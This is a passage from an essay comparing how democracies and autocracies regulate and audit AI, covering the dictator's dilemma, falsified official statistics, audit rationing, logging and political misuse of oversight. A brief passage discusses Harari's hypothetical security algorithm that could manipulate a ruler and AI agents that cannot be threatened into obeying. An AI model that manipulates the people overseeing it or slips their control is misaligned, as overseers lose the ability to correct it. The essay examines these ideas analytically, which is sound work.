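Good judgement is harder still to check, because nobody can list in advance everything a sensible loan officer would notice. An applicant's income may have fallen because of a strike that ended last week, or a letter may show that a relative is pressing the applicant to borrow. An engineer could prove that the officer saw such a file before the loan went out, but not that the officer read it.

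## What the limits mean for regulators in democracies and in autocracies

Logs, planted errors and formal proofs help a regulator only if people report what they find and someone can act on it. Both depend heavily on the political system. A state with few legal restraints has real advantages in overseeing AI, because it can write rules quickly, open any company's files and avoid years in court. But people who work for such a state also have more reason to hide bad news.

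### What a state gains from having few restraints

China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for uses such as lending begin in December 2027, more than six and a half years later. The Chinese rules are much narrower, but American agencies can be slow even when the change is small. Caputo describes how one agency revised a single number, the national limit on fine particles in the air, in a process that took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation.

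Penalties can also come faster in autocracies. China's competition regulator opened a case against Alibaba in December 2020 and fined it 18.2 billion yuan less than four months later, and Alibaba accepted the fine. The European Commission opened its case about Google's shopping service in 2010 and fined the company in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Neither case concerned AI safety, but a large AI developer in Europe could use the same appeals as Google.

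The Chinese state can also get access to companies more easily. Anthropic could tell a committee of British MPs that it would not hand over METR's unredacted report. A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse the police. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary and gained the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors.

In an article reported in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, calls for stronger security reviews and a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. But Chen also complains that AI is outpacing the law and asks government departments to coordinate better. The internet regulator, the police and the industry ministry all inspect or test AI, so China has its own problem of divided jurisdiction.

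Chinese officials also compromise with industry. The draft rules of April 2023 would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. Under the final rules, they must take effective measures to improve its accuracy.

### The dictator's dilemma

In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, the economist Ronald Wintrobe (1998) argues that powerful rulers know little about what their subjects think, because people who fear a ruler will praise him whatever their real opinions. He gives the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music after Greek cities sent him every prize they had for playing the lyre. As a ruler's power grows, he learns less about his subjects' real opinions and so, Wintrobe argues, has more reason to be afraid.

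Wintrobe was writing about whether subjects are loyal, but others have applied the idea to officials. Egorov and Sonin (2024) write that dictators almost always end up in an "informational vacuum" among loyal but incompetent subordinates. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models this mathematically. In the model, repression makes losing power worse for the ruler, who therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, and mistakes become more likely.

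Officials can also alter information before it reaches the country's leaders. *Institutional Ambiguity Enables Successful Centralization* (2025), which covers China and Vietnam, describes local officials who make junior staff change what they have collected. An official in charge of AI could have the same motive, because a provincial office that finds a dangerous fault in a chatbot it approved last month has to report its own mistake.

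Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, turn Wintrobe's idea into a formula. Suppose a popular ruler always sees displays of support, and an unpopular one sees them with probability *q*, which rises with repression. If the ruler's chance of being popular was *p* beforehand, then after a display of support it is

*p / (p + (1 − p) × q)*

As *q* approaches 1, the result falls back to *p*, so the ruler has learned nothing from the cheering.

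The formula also applies to reports on AI. Suppose 80 per cent of the AI services in a province are sound, and the provincial office gives them all clean reports. If the office conceals the faults in one in ten of the faulty services, a service with a clean report has a 98 per cent chance of being sound. If it conceals the faults in nine in ten, the chance is 82 per cent, barely above the 80 per cent chance with no report.

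Gehlbach and colleagues argue that repression does not always make a ruler less secure, because it also makes the security forces easier to mobilise. A very repressive ruler can therefore deploy them as a precaution and survive without knowing who is loyal. Deploying more police may keep a ruler in power, but it does not help a regulator repair a faulty medical AI system.

### What researchers have measured

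Chinese air pollution data provide some of the best evidence that local officials mislead the central government. City officials reported their own readings until the government installed automatic monitors. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported levels just before and after the switch, using 654 statistical tests based on the different dates on which cities changed over. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of particles in the air, rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had shown only about three-quarters of the true level.

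Greenstone and colleagues also found that poorer and dirtier cities had underreported more. After the change, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the false readings had left them poorly protected.

This evidence supports the dictator's dilemma, but it also shows a way out of it, because the central government corrected the readings without elections or a free press. In *China* (2024), the economist David Yang argues that modern China has eased its information problem with technology, a sophisticated bureaucracy and better incentives for officials. Autocracies also have older methods. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) mentions petition systems and opinion polls that only officials may read.

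Chen's monitoring platform could work like the automatic air monitors if it sent test questions directly to AI services. If it only collected reports from provinces and companies, it would miss whatever they left out. Direct tests would be harder to design than air monitors, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is fair or safe.

False reporting is also common in democracies. In Gujarat, India, auditors paid by the factories hid most violations of a pollution limit. Neither pollution study compares political systems, so neither can show that autocracy makes the problem worse.

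Satellites can measure how brightly a country is lit at night, which tends to rise with economic activity and is hard to fake. Luis Martinez, an economist at the University of Chicago, compared this light with reported growth in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. He found that the same increase in light went with higher reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. His main estimate, in the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so 2 per cent growth is reported as 2.7 per cent. Over 20 years at those rates, an economy that had grown by 49 per cent would appear to have grown by 70 per cent.

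The link between light and output varies from country to country, so this is an indirect estimate of exaggeration. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A*, Martinez explains that autocracies inflate their figures for public investment and government spending, but not for trade, which other countries can check against their own. Martinez told VOA (2022) that in democracies, the press, the opposition and freedom of information requests subject such numbers to scrutiny.

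Outsiders can test a public Chinese chatbot, but they can't check how many AI products officials dealt with in a campaign. If AI statistics resemble economic ones, those totals are more likely to be inflated.

A third set of measurements concerns AI, but not its regulation. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that people who fear punishment censor themselves, which leaves less useful data for training AI to recognise dissent. An earlier abstract of the research, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports an experiment with Chinese censorship data in which the AI censor became less accurate as earlier repression increased.

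Foreign data may fill part of the gap. Yang and Margaret Roberts point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies can improve AI that autocracies use for repression. The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law replies in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that people inside China use puns and coded phrases that seldom appear on Western platforms. Law opposes the Chinese government, but the continued use of human censors for ambiguous posts supports his point.

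Nobody has measured whether Chinese officials hide AI faults from Beijing. The conclusion that they do is inferred from evidence on pollution, growth figures and censorship. Police publicly reported that most of the AI companies they inspected had problems with training data, which is some evidence against it. However, the police were exposing companies' failings, and it would be stronger evidence if an office reported its own.

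### When AI returns a ruler's mistakes

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue that machine learning could make an autocrat's information worse. Governments learn from feedback, they write, and autocracies suppress much of it. Predictive policing shows how a program trained on what remains could go wrong:

1. Police arrest people from a group they already distrust.
2. A program learns from the arrest records and marks similar people as dangerous.
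3. Police watch those people more closely and arrest more of them.
4. The new arrests seem to confirm that the program was right.

This also happens in democracies, but there the people it harms can protest, sue or talk to a reporter with some chance of success. In an autocracy, officials and the program may have the same bias, with nobody able to correct either.

An AI regulator could have the same problem. If it trained a checker on past enforcement cases, and officials had mostly punished forbidden political content, the checker would learn to find more of that content. It would have few examples of unfair loan tools to learn from, so its reports would make unfair lending look rare.

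*Spirals of Delusion* supports its argument with examples instead of measurements. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials didn't use the system, and they punished a doctor who had warned colleagues. The case shows that good technology can't help if officials withhold the data, but it doesn't show that AI made anyone's judgement worse.

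Language models could add another loop, because they learn from official propaganda. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur, the language of a heavily repressed minority in China. An official who asked a model in Uyghur about local conditions might get the government's own account back. The researchers measured the share of state media, but the effect on officials is a guess.

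The historian Yuval Noah Harari has moved towards a similar view. In 2018 he argued that AI favours tyranny because it makes central control of information more efficient, but *Nexus* (2024) warns dictators that the technology could control them. Harari imagines a security algorithm that reports to a ruler that his defence minister is planning a coup. The ruler has no independent press, court or parliament to investigate the accusation. If he believes the algorithm, it can remove anyone by accusing them, but if he doesn't, he may be ignoring a real plot.

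*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) adds that security services can't threaten an AI agent into confessing or obeying. Fear, one of an autocrat's main tools, works on the company's managers but not on the software. Both arguments are about what might happen, and no government is known to have lost control in this way.

More recent work disputes the idea that AI will simply strengthen autocrats. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) focuses on where a regime sets the threshold for calling someone a threat. A low threshold angers innocent people, and a high one misses real opponents. Better models can reduce both errors, but the paper argues that regimes will still face this tradeoff because real opponents are rare and people adapt. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) notes that a regime also still needs people to carry out its orders, and they can shirk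 or refuse.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) report in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising even as digital surveillance has spread. They accept that surveillance may have prevented other protests. Their evidence shows that control is incomplete, but it does not show that China's leaders are badly informed.

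Farrell and colleagues wrote before today's language models, which might help a ruler in ways they didn't consider. A model could compare a province's reports with satellite images, purchase records and a million petitions, and find discrepancies. But officials would have to be willing to pass the findings upward, and where bad news ends careers, they may prefer not to ask the model to look.

### How outsiders find failures in democracies

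In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It used a program to select applications for checking, and one of the program's risk indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. A lawyer inside the tax office warned managers in 2017 that the office had acted unlawfully, and the national ombudsman criticised it the same year. Journalists and two members of parliament then uncovered much of the rest. The data protection regulator published its findings in 2020, when the affair was already a national scandal. The government resigned in January 2021.

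State auditors can look for problems before there is a scandal. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that public bodies used and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. The New York State Comptroller found violations of New York City's hiring law that the responsible department had missed. Such auditors can embarrass an agency because the agency doesn't control their budgets or careers.

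Outside scrutiny can take years to work. In March 2017 an Australian tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that the income averaging behind Robodebt could not establish a debt. The department didn't appeal, which kept the argument out of a public court, and continued to send debt notices. By the time the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019, hundreds of thousands of people had received false debts.

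Whistleblowers matter most where outsiders can't see the system. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to agree never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the terms within days. An inspector testing a model at the laboratory would probably not have asked about employment contracts.

These cases don't show that democracies have fewer AI failures. They may make democracies look worse, because failures there reach the newspapers. A fair comparison would need the number of failures that stayed hidden, and nobody has that number for either kind of state.

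### What slows democracies down

Companies can use several of the protections that expose bad agencies to resist good ones too. Caputo describes two US Supreme Court decisions from 2024 that made this easier. One ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, which gives an AI company a better chance of arguing that an old law doesn't cover its new product. The other moved some civil penalty cases from agencies' own judges to courts with juries. These changes give wrongly accused companies a fairer hearing, but they also help every company delay enforcement.

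Lobbying can stop a rule before it reaches a court. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest AI models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Some academics and members of Congress also opposed the bill, so it is hard to isolate the companies' influence. A year later, Newsom signed a law that relied more on disclosure.

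Public pay is another obstacle. The general pay scale for US civil servants is capped below $200,000 a year. Agencies can make some exceptions, but legislators would have to defend paying an engineer more than a minister or a judge.

Elected leaders can also create a version of the dictator's dilemma. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the US labour statistics agency hours after it published weak employment figures. Caputo reports that the administration has since made some career officials easier to dismiss, and that the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that Congress can't protect the heads of expert agencies from removal by the president. An AI evaluator who could lose a job over an unwelcome result has a reason to soften it. Unlike in a dictatorship, though, American courts, reporters and opposition politicians can still ask to see the evidence.

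### Giving reasons when the state uses AI

When governments use AI themselves, they owe people a fuller explanation than private companies do, because someone refused by one bank can try another but can't choose a different welfare office. American agencies generally must record their evidence and give reasons that a court can review. Caputo separates two things an outsider needs to know: why the agency made the decision, and which official or institution is responsible for it.

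Houston's school district judged its teachers, and sometimes dismissed them, using scores that a company calculated by a secret method. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim to go ahead because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. The judge didn't order the company to reveal its method, but the district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

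When an agency refuses someone a benefit, a useful explanation would state the legal rule, the facts the system used, the official responsible for the decision and how to correct a mistake. The agency should take these details from its records, not from an explanation a language model writes afterwards.

Updating a model can also make a benefit harder to get without changing the written rule. For example, an agency's new model might refuse 15 per cent of a fixed set of test applications when the old one refused 10 per cent. Caputo would treat some changes of this kind as amendments to the rule, which require a new public process. A regulator would have to choose the threshold for requiring that process carefully, or agencies would spend months consulting the public about minor software repairs.

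China's 2021 personal information law also gives people a right to an explanation when an automated decision has a major effect on them. But this right is harder to enforce against the state than it is in a democracy. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a person who challenges a politically important system has little chance of an independent ruling.

### Oversight as political control

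In 2022, depositors tried to travel to Henan province to protest because rural banks had frozen their money. Their health codes, which the government had introduced to control covid, turned red and barred them from travelling. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as the clearest case of officials misusing the system. A city inquiry later found that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, and it punished five of those responsible. The officials could repress the depositors by changing a setting in an existing system, without building a new one.

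A regulator that can suspend a chatbot for being unsafe can also suspend it for criticising the government, especially if the law defines safety broadly. Chen describes AI-generated rumours as "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security". Under such a definition, protecting the public also means protecting the party. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, call the ability to govern without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency".

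The effects can cross borders. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* cites a study of a Ugandan chatbot built on an Alibaba model. The chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI can support authoritarian practices, such as mass surveillance, under any type of government, including democracies. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded records from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. The attorney general based the demand on consumer protection, which is also a common basis for investigating AI products that really do mislead people.

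Carrozza and colleagues worry most about countries between democracy and autocracy. China took decades to build its surveillance system, but a government can now buy important parts of one ready-made. A country could likewise acquire AI oversight tools for searching companies' logs before it has courts able to limit their use.

Legislators can reduce the danger by listing the harms a regulator may act on, keeping political opinions off the list, and requiring written reasons for every suspension. Companies should be able to appeal quickly. In an emergency, a suspension could take effect at once and lapse after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it. An autocracy could adopt the same wording, but it would offer little protection unless judges could rule against the government.

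### The choices regulators face

A regulator with a hundred inspectors who can complete 500 audits a year has to ration them. It might use 250 for systems whose mistakes could kill or ruin people, 150 for systems named in complaints or news reports, and 100 for systems it picks at random. If 20 of the random 100 broke a rule, the true share of systems breaking a rule would probably be between 12 and 28 per cent. The estimate is rough, but repeating the random audits every year would reveal a large change.

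In a democracy, journalists and researchers can test public chatbots without official help. The regulator's inspectors are more useful where outsiders can't go, such as inside AI laboratories or in a bank's lending records. An autocracy that silences outsiders also has to do their testing itself. Its best substitute for them may be central inspectors who retest services that the provinces have already passed. If they retested 200 at random and found 30 faulty, about 10 to 20 per cent of all the passed services would probably be faulty.

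If the centre punishes every province that has faulty services, officials will hide more of those services the following year. It would do better to punish concealment and reward provinces whose findings match the repeat tests, as Gujarat did with its auditors. This requires leaders to tolerate bad news, which no inspection rule can force them to do.

Regulators also have to decide what companies must record. Storing these records is cheap. If a system makes ten million decisions a day and each record takes 20 kilobytes, a year of records fills 73 terabytes. Even at $50 per terabyte a month, keeping them for another year would cost about $44,000.

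The loss of privacy is a bigger problem. An inspector can use a log of loan decisions to find discrimination, but officials can use a log of every chatbot conversation to find out who asked about a banned protest. A democracy could require full records of decisions about credit, jobs and benefits, allow ordinary conversations to be kept for only a short time, and make officials get a court order to read them. Where the police can read everything, people who know this will censor what they type, so the logs will reveal less about how the system behaves when people write freely.

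Regulators can reasonably leave a system unaudited if its mistakes are small, visible and easy to reverse. A program that suggests films meets this test because its users can see a bad suggestion and ignore it. At $100 an hour, a 300-hour audit costs $30,000, which is too much to spend on such a program. A tool that rejects job applicants fails the test even if each mistake seems minor, because the applicants rarely learn what happened.

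Regulators' hardest choice is whether to slow deployment when nobody can check a system well enough. For fairly common faults, a limited release can provide the missing evidence. A hospital could use a diagnostic tool on 3,000 patients while doctors independently examined every case. If the tool failed once in 1,000 cases, the doctors would expect about three failures and could correct them before anyone was harmed. Other patients would get the tool later, which is a loss if it is better than the doctors.

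A limited release gives much less protection against catastrophe. One copy of a model that can break into computer networks may be enough to cause a disaster, and months without an incident would be weak evidence of safety. A regulator could keep such a model off the internet, restrict it to a few supervised users or refuse permission until the developer produced better evidence. In a democracy, the regulator would need legal authority to do this and would have to defend its decision in court with incomplete evidence.

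Chinese officials already have more power to stop a product, but they are under pressure to spread AI. The government's "AI Plus" programme, which David Cowhig (2026) describes as a national strategy, promotes AI in industry, medicine, public services and law enforcement. If a local official's career depends on how many hospitals adopt AI, they have a reason to approve a doubtful tool and keep quiet about its mistakes. Temporarily limiting the tool to ten hospitals would weaken that incentive, and even a small team of central inspectors could visit all ten.
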